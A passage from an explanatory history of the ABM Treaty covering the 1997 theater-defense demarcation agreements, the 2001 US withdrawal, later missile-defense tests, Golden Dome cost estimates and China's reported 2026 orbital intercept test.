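The Geneva talks continued and made some progress on announcing ABM tests in advance and letting each side inspect selected sites. The Bush administration kept Reagan's proposal for testing in space, and the Soviets kept rejecting it. When Bush and Gorbachev signed START on 31 July 1991, their governments still disagreed about what the ABM Treaty allowed.

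## Separating permitted theater defenses from banned strategic ones, 1993–2000

President Bill Clinton's administration ended the dispute over the broad interpretation with a letter to Senator Claiborne Pell on 13 July 1993. Thomas Graham, acting director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told Pell that the administration considered the narrow interpretation "the correct interpretation". Graham wrote that the ban on developing, testing and deploying mobile defenses applied "without regard to the technology utilized", as Malamud (1993) reports in *U.S. to Adhere to "Narrow" ABM Interpretation*. Clinton called the narrow interpretation a legal duty, but this stopped no experiments because Reagan and Bush had already kept to it as a policy.

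Clinton also gave up Bush's attempt to loosen the treaty, which had looked promising. In October 1991, Gorbachev offered to discuss American proposals for non-nuclear missile defenses. According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000), the Soviet Union had never before agreed to discuss a system that would violate the treaty. The Soviet Union dissolved that December, and the Americans continued the discussions with Russia. Bush's negotiators wanted five or six defended sites instead of one, hundreds more interceptors, and satellites that could do the work of ABM radars. Clinton withdrew all these proposals, as his administration explained in *Presidential Decisions on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and Theater Ballistic Missile Defenses*. Theater missile defense, which protects against shorter-range missiles, became the Pentagon's top missile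 defense priority.

### THAAD and the missing definition

Iraq had fired almost 90 ballistic missiles at Israel and coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War. Many were al-Husayns, which *Legal Implications of United States Ballistic Missile Defense Systems* (Sorge, 1995) describes as Soviet Scuds that the Iraqis had modified to fly 600 kilometers. The Army's Patriot missiles performed poorly against them, and the Pentagon wanted a better defense.

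Its main project was the Theater High Altitude Area Defense, or THAAD. A mobile launcher would fire a 600-kilogram interceptor whose motor burned for 17 seconds, bringing it to about 2.7 kilometers per second. The interceptor would release a kill vehicle, which would find the warhead with an infrared sensor and destroy it by colliding with it. THAAD could intercept missiles both in the upper atmosphere and above it, so one battery could protect a much larger area than a Patriot battery.

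The treaty did not limit theater defenses themselves, but Article VI forbade giving them the ability to stop strategic missiles or testing them in an ABM mode. The United States had insisted on this in 1972 because it feared that the Soviets would turn anti-aircraft missiles into missile defenses. Now the same rule put its own THAAD program at risk. If THAAD counted as an ABM system, the United States could not test it, because Article V banned developing and testing mobile ABM systems.

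The exact boundary between theater and strategic defenses was unclear because the treaty did not define a strategic missile. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains that the 1972 agreement on offensive arms covered land-based missiles with ranges above 5,500 kilometers, but also some submarines that carried the SS-N-5, a Soviet missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometers. By that standard, a defense against China's CSS-2, which could fly 3,500 kilometers, might have counted as an ABM system.

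The Pentagon's own guideline was stricter. In 1972 John Foster, its research director, told the Senate that he would draw the line at targets faster than two kilometers per second or interceptions above 40 kilometers. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Robert Bell* (1997), Bell, a National Security Council official, recalled that Foster's personal view later became internal guidance. According to the Congressional Research Service, crossing Foster's line led to a closer review but did not make a test illegal.

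### How speed limits range

A missile's speed when its engine stops largely determines how far it can fly. For any distance, one path needs the least speed, and engineers call it the minimum-energy trajectory. Ignoring the air and the earth's rotation, the speed *v* at the surface on that path follows from this formula:

v² = (2μ/R) · sin(θ/2) / (1 + sin(θ/2))

R is the earth's radius, 6,371 kilometers. The earth's gravitational parameter, μ, measures the strength of its gravity and is about 398,600 km³/s², so 2μ/R is 125.1 km²/s². The angle θ, in radians, is the missile's range divided by R.

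- For 3,500 kilometers, θ is 0.549 and sin(θ/2) is 0.271. Then v² = 125.1 × 0.271/1.271 = 26.7, and v is about 5.2 kilometers per second.
- For 10,000 kilometers, θ is 1.570 and sin(θ/2) is 0.707. Then v² = 125.1 × 0.707/1.707 = 51.8, and v is about 7.2 kilometers per second.

| Missile or distance | Range | Minimum speed |
|---|---|---|
| Iraqi al-Husayn | 600 km | 2.4 km/s |
| Soviet SS-N-5 | 1,400 km | 3.5 km/s |
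| Chinese CSS-2 | 3,500 km | 5.2 km/s |
| Shortest-range ICBM under the 1972 definition | 5,500 km | 6.1 km/s |
| Typical intercontinental flight | 10,000 km | 7.2 km/s |

Even the al-Husayn was too fast for Foster's guideline. But a limit of five kilometers per second would fall between the speeds of most theater missiles and those of the ICBMs. It suits the CSS-2 better than the table suggests, because a real missile gains speed gradually as it climbs. On the same path, the CSS-2 would be moving at about 5.0 kilometers per second at an altitude of 100 kilometers.

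Target speed was a useful test because nobody could fake it. The formula gives the lowest possible speed for each distance, so a target that never exceeds five kilometers per second cannot be on an intercontinental path. Other countries could also measure the speed with their own radars and satellites, without needing to know why a crew had switched on a radar, the question that had kept the SA-5 dispute going for years.

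The test had a gap for submarine-launched missiles, because submarines can move closer before firing. A warhead fired from 2,500 kilometers away needs a speed of only about 4.5 kilometers per second, so a country could lawfully practice intercepting similar targets.

### Four years of bargaining

In late 1993 the United States proposed that an interceptor should count as an ABM interceptor only if tests had shown that it could destroy a target moving faster than five kilometers per second. Russia wanted to set the limit at three kilometers per second and apply it to what an interceptor could do, even if untested. A missile needs a speed of three kilometers per second to fly only about 1,000 kilometers, so the Russian rule would have brought most of the better theater defenses under the treaty.

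Russia also proposed limiting the speed of theater interceptors themselves to three kilometers per second. THAAD would have met that limit, but the Navy was considering interceptors with speeds of 4.0 to 4.8 kilometers per second. The Americans offered to accept the limit for land-based interceptors if they could conduct up to six tests a year of faster sea-based ones. After Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections and objected to the talks, the administration went back to proposing a limit only on the speed of targets. Lang notes that in April 1995 the Pentagon found on its own authority that the Navy system complied with the treaty, provided that nobody tested it in an ABM mode.

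By November 1995 the two countries had agreed on the slower interceptors. They reached agreement on the faster ones in March 1997, when Clinton and Russian President Boris Yeltsin met in Helsinki. Yeltsin wanted an agreement partly because the Russian parliament, the Duma, would not otherwise consider START II, a 1993 treaty to cut each side's strategic warheads to between 3,000 and 3,500.

### The agreements of September 1997

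The United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed the resulting agreements in New York on 26 September 1997. The Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997) covers slower interceptors, and its *Second Agreed Statement* (1997) covers faster ones and weapons in space.

| Theater defense | Target limits in tests | Status under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptors up to 3 km/s, based on land, at sea or in the air | 5 km/s and 3,500 km | Automatically lawful if tests stay within the limits |
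| Interceptors above 3 km/s, based on land, at sea or in the air | 5 km/s and 3,500 km | Each country decides whether its own system complies |
| Interceptors in space, or devices that could replace them | None, since testing is banned | Development, testing and deployment banned |

If THAAD hit a target that had flown 3,000 kilometers at 4.9 kilometers per second, nobody could argue that it was an ABM system, because the First Agreed Statement deems such a defense "not to have been given capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles". THAAD would lose that protection if the Army fired it at a target moving at six kilometers per second. The Navy could test an interceptor that reached 4.5 kilometers per second only against the same slow targets, and even then the new agreements would not settle whether it was an ABM system. The United States would have to judge that under Article VI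 and the secret 1978 definition of testing in an ABM mode, which the agreements left in force.

The figure of three kilometers per second therefore separated slower systems from faster ones. It did not limit speed, although some American critics thought it did. The State Department's *Fact Sheet on First Agreed Statement* (1997) defines the slower systems by their "maximum demonstrated velocities", so an interceptor capable of exceeding three kilometers per second still counted as slower if it had never done so in a test.

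The negotiators closed a familiar loophole that let a country call some launches of an interceptor air-defense tests. If a country tested a missile "even once" against a ballistic target, it had to treat that type of missile as an interceptor in every later launch.

They treated space differently because they could find no workable line there between theater and strategic defenses. Bell pointed out that a laser able to burn through a theater missile could also burn through an ICBM. An orbiting interceptor might even hit the ICBM more easily, since a long-range missile spends more time above the atmosphere. The Second Agreed Statement therefore bans developing, testing and deploying space-based interceptors against theater missiles, as well as components "based on other physical principles" that could substitute for them. Unlike Agreed Statement D of 1972, it covers future technology and testing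 in the same sentence.

Russia did not get a ban on sensors in space. Bell said the slower defenses could use information from any satellite, as long as the interceptor was never tested against a strategic target and the satellite did not take over a radar's job of guiding the interception. The second condition reflected the old distinction between an adjunct and a component, which was becoming harder to apply because the United States was planning satellites that could track a warhead accurately enough for THAAD to launch an interceptor before its own radar had detected the target.

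A separate agreement, printed in the Arms Control Association's *Special Section*, required the countries to exchange information on THAAD, the Navy system and the Russian S-300V. They had to announce each interceptor launch against a ballistic target at least ten days ahead and give the launch locations of the interceptor and the target. Every year they had to report the status of each program, the highest speed its interceptor had reached and an upper limit on its radar's power. Inviting each other to watch tests was optional. The agreement listed the S-300V as a theater defense. In the 1980s the Americans, who called it the SA-12, had accused the Soviets of disguising it as an air-defense weapon.

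Each country also declared that it had no plans to test theater defenses against multiple warheads or strategic warheads, or to build land- or air-based interceptors faster than 5.5 kilometers per second or sea-based interceptors faster than 4.5. Russia had wanted bans on these activities but got statements that any government could change, with consultations if it did.

### What a defense has done and what it could do

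Russia worried about latent capability, meaning that an American theater defense might stop strategic warheads without ever having been tested against them. It had some reason to worry, because the speed at which an interceptor and its target approach each other rises proportionally less than the target's own speed. If THAAD meets a target head-on, this closing speed is 7.7 kilometers per second for a target at the legal limit of 5, and 9.7 for an ICBM warhead moving at 7. The ICBM warhead is 40 percent faster than the legal target, but the closing speed is only about 26 percent higher.

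In *THAAD-Like High Altitude Theater Missile Defense*, He and Qiu (2003), two researchers from the institute that designs China's nuclear weapons, simulated the last seconds of a THAAD-like kill vehicle's flight against targets of different speeds. They estimated the vehicle's fuel from a published drawing and guessed at what they could not find. The simulated vehicle had nearly the same chance of hitting a strategic warhead as a theater one. They concluded that closing speed alone could not separate theater defenses from strategic ones.

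Their model had one interceptor and one target, and they warned that it could not show whether a real system would work. It also left out much of what makes strategic defense difficult. A faster warhead gives the radar less time, so a battery can protect a smaller area. Philip Coyle, who had directed the Pentagon's operational testing, and John Rhinelander, the legal adviser to the 1972 delegation, were less worried. In *National Missile Defense and the ABM Treaty* (2001), they report that Army officials said THAAD in its existing form could not intercept ICBMs. But information from satellites and other radars could make up for some of the limits of THAAD's own radar, and Russia could not have known how much from the test record.

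Judging a defense by what it could do would have addressed this worry directly, but each country would have had to estimate how well the other's seekers, computers and data links performed. Those estimates would have been disputable, and a cautious government would have assumed the worst. The negotiators had faced the same difficulty with SDI's sensors and had never solved it. Testing only against slow targets was a restriction the Russians could verify. It also left the Americans with less confidence in how THAAD would perform against an ICBM, and an untested defense is a poor basis for risking a nuclear war. The limit on target speed therefore offered real protection, though less than one might assume from so precise a number.

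For faster interceptors, which could cover more territory, the agreements combined both approaches by limiting the targets but leaving the question of capability open. They also set the principle that theater defenses must not pose a "realistic threat" to another party's strategic nuclear force. Supporters of the treaty complained that this weakened it. A defense that could stop 50 of Russia's roughly 6,000 strategic warheads would pose no realistic threat to the whole force, but its interceptors would have the capability that Article VI prohibited. Russia had asked for limits on the number and location of theater defenses, which would have addressed this, but the Americans had refused.

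### The charge that the treaty was growing

American conservatives thought the agreements restricted too much. Spring and Holmes (1995), in *Clinton's ABM Treaty Muddle*, argued that the treaty was never meant to limit theater defenses and that any line between theater and strategic defense would be arbitrary. They expected the Pentagon to build "dumbed down" systems to satisfy the Russians, with slower interceptors, weaker radars and no data from outside sensors. Another Heritage Foundation paper said that the agreements would turn the treaty into an "Anti-Theater Ballistic Missile Treaty".

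The agreements did add obligations. The 1972 treaty did not mention space-based theater interceptors, and the Second Agreed Statement explicitly banned them. Clinton's officials replied that the treaty already prohibited any such weapon because it would also have been able to stop strategic missiles. That is persuasive, but the explicit ban was still a new obligation, even if it prohibited little that the treaty had allowed. The limits on test targets were also firm commitments for the faster systems, which only Article VI and a secret definition had covered before.

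The prediction about weakened systems is harder to support. Bell said that all six of the Pentagon's main theater programs complied as designed, and the agreements allowed five of them to use data from satellites. In the mid-1990s FlightGlobal reported that the Army expected THAAD to be operational around 2000, but by 2001 the date had slipped to 2008. There is little reason to blame the treaty for this delay, since none of THAAD's planned tests would have exceeded the limits. The limits could still have weakened systems in a subtler way, if engineers avoided a faster interceptor so that officials would not have to change their annual declaration and explain the change to Russia. Critics expected this, but they could not point to a design that the Pentagon had rejected for that reason.

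### Why the agreements never entered into force

The Agreed Statements could take effect only together with a third document, the Memorandum of Understanding on succession, which all five countries had to ratify first. The memorandum named Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine as the Soviet Union's successors under the treaty. Together, these four countries could have one defended site and fifteen launchers at test ranges.

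Russia had practical reasons for wanting partners in the treaty. Its main ABM test range was in Kazakhstan, and it used early-warning radars in other former republics. The treaty required new radars of this kind to be on the edge of a country's territory, and it banned transferring ABM components to other states. The memorandum solved most of these problems by treating the four countries' combined territory as a single territory.

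American opponents saw the memorandum as an opportunity to challenge the treaty. Spring (1998) argued in *The Clinton Administration's Dangerous ABM Agreements* that the treaty had expired with the Soviet Union and that Clinton was trying to revive it. Others feared that the United States would be outvoted four to one whenever it sought an amendment.

Clinton at first maintained that the memorandum did not change the treaty's substance and so did not need the Senate's consent. His officials suggested that Congress had already permitted the Agreed Statements, because a 1996 defense law used the same limits of five kilometers per second and 3,500 kilometers. The Heritage Foundation answered that the law did not mention interceptor speed. It also compared Clinton's position to Reagan's attempt to reinterpret the treaty without the Senate, which had angered Sam Nunn. In 1997 Clinton agreed to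 seek the Senate's consent for both documents, after senators made submission of the memorandum a condition of approving changes to an unrelated treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

Clinton promised to submit all the 1997 agreements to the Senate once the Duma had approved START II, which it did not do until April 2000. The Duma also approved the 1997 agreements. By then Clinton was seeking larger changes to the ABM Treaty so that the United States could build a limited national defense, and the Congressional Research Service thought he might delay submitting the earlier agreements while he did so. On 17 April, according to the Arms Control Association, 25 Republican senators wrote to oppose his approach. They were nine short of the 34 votes needed to defeat the agreements if every senator voted, but they included the majority leader, Trent Lott, and the chairman of the Foreign Relations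 Committee, Jesse Helms.

Losing a Senate vote on the memorandum could have harmed the treaty more than delaying the vote. Many senators wanted to widen the debate to the whole treaty, and rejecting the memorandum would have strengthened the argument that the United States no longer had a treaty partner. Clinton left office in January 2001 without sending the agreements to the Senate.

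## The US withdrawal and the testing that followed, 2001–2026

George W. Bush became president in January 2001 intending to defend the whole country against missiles, which Article I of the ABM Treaty forbade. He wanted to be able to stop a small attack from what his officials called rogue states, such as North Korea or Iran. North Korea had fired a three-stage rocket over Japan in August 1998. Neither country could yet reach the United States with a missile, but a defense would take years to build. In a speech on 1 May 2001, Bush said the country had to "move beyond" the treaty.

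His staff had not decided what that meant. *The 10th Anniversary of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Withdrawal* (Haislmaier and Holmes, 2013) includes recollections from several officials who worked on the decision. John Rood, who joined the National Security Council staff that spring, asked his superior, Robert Joseph, about the phrase. Joseph said they still had to define it. It could mean amending the treaty, leaving it in stages or leaving it outright, which Rood preferred.

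### Why Bush did not seek amendments

Colin Powell, the secretary of state, wanted to change the treaty as little as possible, and only when a planned test conflicted with it. Clinton had tried something similar, asking Russia to accept a first set of amendments and then immediately begin talks on more. Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, compared Clinton's method to cutting off a dog's tail an inch at a time. The Russians had seen little benefit in a concession that would only lead to more requests.

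Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, asked for a paper on how the treaty would have to be amended to allow a national missile defense. Rood went through the treaty article by article and found that the amendments would reverse its meaning by changing a few words. Article I would have to permit a defense of national territory, and Article VI would have to permit making other weapons able to stop strategic missiles. Rood recalled that Rice never spoke of amending the treaty again.

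His paper showed that no small amendment would allow every kind of defense the administration might want, but it left open whether the two countries could have agreed to allow a limited one. Bush's father had asked for five or six sites and several hundred interceptors, and a treaty with those numbers would still have restrained both governments. But such a deal would not have lifted Article V's ban on sea-based, air-based and space-based defenses, and Bush's Pentagon wanted to explore all three.

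Powell persuaded his colleagues to try one alternative. American officials briefed General Yuri Baluyevsky, the deputy chief of the Russian general staff, on the planned tests to see whether Russia would accept them as lawful. Baluyevsky said they would clearly violate the treaty. Rood agreed, and said later that this was "the very point of the activity".

As a candidate, Bush had promised to offer Russia amendments and to withdraw only if it refused them. The Arms Control Association notes that his administration never proposed any, so nobody can say what Russia would have accepted.

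### The postponed tests of October 2001

On 25 October 2001, Rumsfeld announced that he was delaying missile defense tests because they might violate the treaty. In the main test, an interceptor would try to hit a mock warhead over the Pacific while a Navy ship tracked the target with its Aegis radar, which the Navy had built for air defense. An anonymous official told The Washington Post that the treaty was "already constraining us in a very material way".

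The Pentagon had already postponed the same test three weeks earlier for a different reason, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Missile Test Charade* (2001). On 5 October, a spokesman had said engineers needed more time to check the kill vehicle's hardware and software on the ground. When a reporter raised this on 29 October, Rumsfeld answered that he had simply told officials not to violate the treaty in the three or four cases he had been dealing with. If a technical problem would have stopped one of those cases anyway, he said, "that's life". The interceptor flew on 3 December, without the ship's radar, and hit its target.

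The legal objection was strong, though Rumsfeld attributed it to "a small cluster of lawyers". The Americans had complained for years that the Soviets were operating air-defense radars, including one from the SA-5 missile system, during ABM tests at Sary Shagan. Using an Aegis radar to observe an American intercept test would have been nearly the same thing, and the 1978 definition of testing in an ABM mode arguably covered it.

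Critics replied that the test did not need the ship. Its radar would play no part in the interception, and the Pentagon had no plan at the time to use Aegis ships in a national defense. In June 2001, officials told the Senate that no test in the coming year would violate the treaty, but in July they said they had added an Aegis ship to a test planned for February 2002 and would begin building a new test site in Alaska. The Carnegie Endowment reported that many experts thought the purpose was to force a decision on the treaty, and Rood's remark about the Baluyevsky briefing supports that view.

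Observing an intercept test with Aegis radars would have been more useful preparation than the critics allowed, because by late 2004 Aegis destroyers were patrolling near North Korea to give the national missile defense early tracking data. But missing one test in 2001 can hardly have delayed that work much.

The Alaska site conflicted more seriously with the treaty. The Pentagon planned five interceptor silos at Fort Greely, near Fairbanks, and called them part of a test range, which the treaty let a country add by notifying the other side. But as Coyle and Rhinelander pointed out in 2001, the Army could not safely fire test missiles from Fort Greely because they would pass over populated areas. Officials also said the silos would provide an emergency defense. Interceptors that are ready for war and never launched in tests count as deployed, and the treaty allowed the United States to deploy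 interceptors only in North Dakota.

Coyle and Rhinelander thought the treaty still allowed nearly a decade of useful testing. The ground-based interceptor had hit its target in two of four attempts, both times with help from a guidance beacon on the target. They expected it to need at least twenty more flights before realistic trials made sense. Its new booster was about a year and a half late. The Navy's interceptor was too slow to catch an ICBM, and the planned space-based laser was too heavy for any existing American rocket.

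### Notice, lawsuits and the end of START II

Bush gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, in diplomatic notes to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. The treaty required him to state the "extraordinary events" behind the decision. The notes cited the efforts of states and other groups to acquire nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, the willingness of some to use them against the United States, and the spread of long-range missiles. The attacks of 11 September had made the second reason more persuasive to the public, although the hijackers had used airliners, which no missile defense could have stopped. The treaty let each country judge its own interests, so Russia had no legal way to contest the reasons. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002.

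Some of Bush's officials had believed that the treaty was no longer in force. In the 1990s, Douglas Feith, then a lawyer in private practice, had represented about forty members of Congress in a lawsuit arguing that it had lapsed when the Soviet Union dissolved. The court declined to rule until Congress and the administration had tried harder to settle the matter themselves. Feith became an under secretary of defense in 2001, and Rumsfeld told him that Bush would treat the treaty as valid and withdraw under its terms, which avoided a legal argument the administration might have lost.

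On 11 June 2002, Representative Dennis Kucinich and 31 other members of Congress who supported the treaty sued Bush, arguing that a treaty is part of the law of the land and that a president cannot end one without Congress. Judge John Bates dismissed *Kucinich v. Bush* on 30 December. He held that individual members had no standing to sue over an injury to Congress as a whole, and that the dispute was a political question for the other branches.

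Congress as a whole had done nothing to stop Bush. In early September 2001, the Senate Armed Services Committee had voted 13 to 12 to require congressional approval for tests that would violate the treaty. Its chairman, Carl Levin, who had helped write the similar limit of 1987, dropped the provision after the attacks of 11 September. Bush ended the treaty without a vote in either house, although senators had spent three years in the 1980s establishing that Reagan could not reinterpret it without their consent.

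The Russian president, Vladimir Putin, called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. He proposed deep cuts in offensive weapons the same day. In May 2002 he and Bush signed the Moscow Treaty, which limited each country to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012, a reduction of about two-thirds.

On 14 June 2002, the day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have required both countries to get rid of all their land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Coyle and Rhinelander had warned that Russia would do this, because the Duma had made its approval of START II depend on the ABM Treaty. But START II was already stalled before Bush withdrew. It had never entered into force, because the Duma had also insisted on American approval of the 1997 agreements on theater defenses,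 which Clinton had not sent to the Senate.

### What the United States built and tested

Construction of the silos at Fort Greely, Alaska, began on 15 June 2002, two days after the treaty ended. That December, Bush ordered the Pentagon to begin operating a national missile defense in 2004, and crews lowered the first interceptor into its silo in July of that year. Rood told a Heritage Foundation audience in 2012 that the United States had thirty interceptors and had put radars in Japan and Turkey. Articles I and III of the treaty would have prohibited the Alaska site, and Article IX would have prohibited deploying ABM radars abroad.

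Getting the interceptors to work was harder. The Pentagon attempted no interceptions between December 2002 and December 2004, while it was filling the first silos. In the next two tests, in December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptor failed to launch. From June 2002 to the end of 2023, ground-based interceptors hit their targets in eight of fourteen attempts, not counting one test in which the target failed. They first destroyed a target with the range of an ICBM on 30 May 2017. In March 2019, the Pentagon fired two interceptors one after the other. The first hit the mock warhead, and the second hit the most threatening piece left.

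The treaty had allowed tests like these, but only at agreed ranges. The persistent problem was the kill vehicle, which Bush had fielded before engineers finished developing it. The Pentagon spent more than a billion dollars on a replacement, then canceled it in August 2019 because of design problems.

The treaty's ban on testing sea-based ABM systems did eventually matter. The Navy's SM-3 interceptor first hit a short-range target in January 2002, when the treaty was still in force but allowed tests of theater defenses. On 16 November 2020, the destroyer *John Finn* fired a larger version, developed by the United States and Japan, at a target representing an ICBM. The ship used tracking data from sensors elsewhere, and the interceptor destroyed the target northeast of Hawaii. Article V would have banned this test, which took place eighteen years after the US withdrawal. A single success is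 weak evidence of how the interceptor would perform against decoys or several missiles at once.

The Airborne Laser, a Boeing 747 with a chemical laser in its nose, destroyed a short-range missile off the coast of California on 11 February 2010, while the missile was still under power. The treaty might have allowed even this test, since the target was not a strategic missile. Robert Gates, the defense secretary, had already cut the program back. He told Congress in 2009 that the laser would have to be twenty to thirty times as powerful to work from a safe distance. With the existing laser, the aircraft would have had to circle inside Iran to shoot down Iranian missiles. The Pentagon ended the program in 2011.

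The United States launched two experimental tracking satellites in September 2009. In February 2013, a ship used their data to fire an SM-3 interceptor at a medium-range target before the ship's own radar had found it, and the interceptor hit. Because the United States had withdrawn from the treaty in 2002, lawyers did not have to decide, as the treaty would have required, whether the satellites were adjuncts, which helped the radar, or components, which replaced it. Even without the treaty, the government did not build the large network of such satellites that planners had wanted since the 1990s, mainly because of its cost.

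Agreed Statement E had banned developing interceptors that carried more than one independently guided warhead, or kill vehicle. After the US withdrew from the treaty, the Pentagon began building one, and a prototype hovered in a test chamber in December 2008. Defense Secretary Robert Gates canceled the program the following spring.

Space-based weapons, the main focus of the ban, made the least progress. The Pentagon closed its space-based laser project in 2002 after Congress cut the funding. In 2007, Congress refused even the $10 million that the Missile Defense Agency, a successor to SDIO, requested to plan tests of interceptors in space.

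| Defense | Under the treaty | Result after the withdrawal | Main obstacle since 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-based interceptors | Testing allowed at agreed ranges, but deployment in Alaska banned | In silos from 2004, with eight hits in fourteen attempts by the end of 2023 | Unreliable kill vehicles |
| Ship-based interceptors against ICBM targets | Testing and deployment banned | One hit, in November 2020 | Time needed to develop a faster interceptor |
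| Airborne Laser | Banned against strategic missiles, arguably allowed against theater ones | Destroyed a short-range missile in 2010 | Short range and high cost |
| Tracking satellites | Banned if they could replace a radar | Supplied data for a successful interception in 2013 | Cost |
| Space-based interceptors | Testing and deployment banned | No publicly known American attempt to hit a missile from orbit by early December 2026 | Cost and the number of satellites needed |

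Supporters of withdrawal often cited programs in this table as proof that the treaty had held back technology. Rood said in 2012 that THAAD was "no longer dumbed down", but he did not say how its design had changed. He also pointed to a planned version of the SM-3 that would defend the United States from bases in Europe, but the Pentagon canceled it the next year.

### Golden Dome

President Donald Trump revived plans for space-based interceptors on 27 January 2025, when he ordered a defense of the whole country against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles. He later named the system Golden Dome, and in May 2025 he said it would cost $175 billion and be in service before he left office in January 2029. Like SDI's planners, his officials want to hit missiles in the boost phase, and the interceptors would resemble SDI's Brilliant Pebbles.

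The program's head, General Michael Guetlein, has raised the estimate to $185 billion. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) put the cost of a system with the capabilities in Trump's order at about $1.2 trillion over twenty years. Space-based interceptors account for 60 percent of that, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). The budget office assumed 7,800 satellites, enough to engage ten ICBMs launched at nearly the same time.

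So many satellites are necessary because they move, and at any moment nearly all of them are too far away to help. Suppose an interceptor has 150 seconds to reach a rising missile and averages five kilometers per second. It can cover 750 kilometers, so only satellites inside a circle of that radius, with an area of about 1.8 million square kilometers, are close enough. A sphere 500 kilometers above the earth has an area of about 593 million square kilometers, so if the satellites are evenly spread, about one in 336 is within reach. If each satellite carries one interceptor, firing two at each of ten missiles would take 20 × 336, or roughly 6,700 satellites, which is close to the budget office's figure.

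An attacker who launched twenty missiles from the same area would double that requirement. The budget office estimates that the space layer would cost about $720 billion, or $72 billion for each missile it could engage at once. In 1966, McNamara found that the Soviets could sometimes offset a dollar of American defense by spending 25 cents. A new ICBM costs far less than $72 billion, so the cost ratio now looks much worse for the defender.

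NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) reports Guetlein's claim that such estimates are too high because outsiders "just take the cost of a legacy system" and multiply it. He may be partly right, since launches and satellites have become much cheaper. The budget office also described its design as illustrative, so the two figures may be for different systems, and Guetlein's $185 billion covers only about the first ten years. But cheaper satellites do not reduce the number required, which would fall only with a faster interceptor, more time or a smaller attack.

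Congress has been reluctant to pay for Golden Dome. Novelly (2026), in *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility*, reports that the program received $24.4 billion in 2025 and requested $17.5 billion more in 2026, nearly all of it through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the majority party pass spending alone. At a hearing on 29 September 2026, Senator Angus King said nationwide coverage appeared to be "not in the cards". In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* proposed $9.4 billion from the regular budget. Lawrence (2026), in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, reports that the committee's Republican majority said relying on reconciliation "threatens" the program.

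The interceptors are still at an early stage. SpaceX and Northrop Grumman finished ground tests in the summer of 2026, according to *SpaceX, Northrop Grumman complete Golden Dome tests* (Mullick, 2026). The Russian state agency Sputnik reported in Chinese that the first tests involved sending sensor data to an interceptor and checking its engine (*美国“金穹”反导系统首次测试成功*, 2026). On 11 August, Guetlein said that the companies were moving on to testing their technology in space. The Space Force has committed $3.2 billion to twelve companies and hopes to first test the system in 2028.

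### China's test and the end of limits on offensive weapons

China appears to have been the first to try intercepting a missile from orbit. In late October 2026, a Chinese satellite called Shiyan-33 fired a projectile at a missile launched from the earth, according to three people quoted in *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. They did not say whether it hit. ABC News' *China tested space weapon in October* (2026) also reports a weapons test, citing two sources of its own. The Pentagon has said it knows of the incident and that China is developing weapons that threaten American security, but it has not confirmed any details of the test. China has not commented.

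Outside evidence for the test is thin. LeoLabs, a company that tracks satellites by radar, looked back through its data and found slightly unusual behavior on 2 September and 27 October, but not enough to link the satellite to a weapon, according to Novelly's *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome* (2026). Other observers noticed that the satellite's path lined up with a missile launch from Taiyuan on 31 October, though Trevithick's *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor* (2026) calls that connection unconfirmed. American intelligence apparently recognized the test, but companies that track the same orbits missed it at the time.

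The ABM Treaty never bound China, which might have carried out its test even if the treaty had survived. But the United States can no longer object on the grounds that it follows a stricter standard itself. When reporters asked Trump about the Chinese test, he replied, "We test weapons in space. We're leading in space right now."

In a joint statement in May 2025, Russia and China called Golden Dome destabilizing and said that it would turn space into a battlefield. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had held each country to 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia offered to keep observing the main limits, but the United States declined because it wanted a better agreement that included China, as Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) recounts.

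In September, a Kremlin spokesman called for negotiations on a replacement (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). Before the leaders of Russia, China and the United States met in China in November, *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (The Moscow Times, 2026) relayed a report that the three countries were discussing a promise to restrict the use of AI in nuclear arsenals. After the meeting, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said it could become a starting point but that there was no reason to expect formal arms control talks soon (Sputnik, *俄副外长：核军控对话近期不会重启*, 2026).

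### Was the withdrawal harmless, necessary or provocative?

Joseph and Rood argued in 2012 that events had proved the treaty's defenders wrong. *The New York Times* had called the withdrawal an invitation to an arms race, and Rood said that no such race had followed. He had a good case at the time, because Russia had reacted mildly and both countries had gone on cutting their arsenals. The cuts continued until 2018, when both met New START's limits. Coyle and Rhinelander had feared that the other nuclear treaties would collapse after the ABM Treaty, but START I lasted until it expired in 2009.

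The claim looks weaker in 2026. Missile defense became a constant obstacle to further agreements. When Russia signed New START in 2010, it declared that the treaty could last only if the United States did not greatly expand its defenses. But other disputes did more to end New START. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 during its war in Ukraine, and the two governments could not agree whether to include China.

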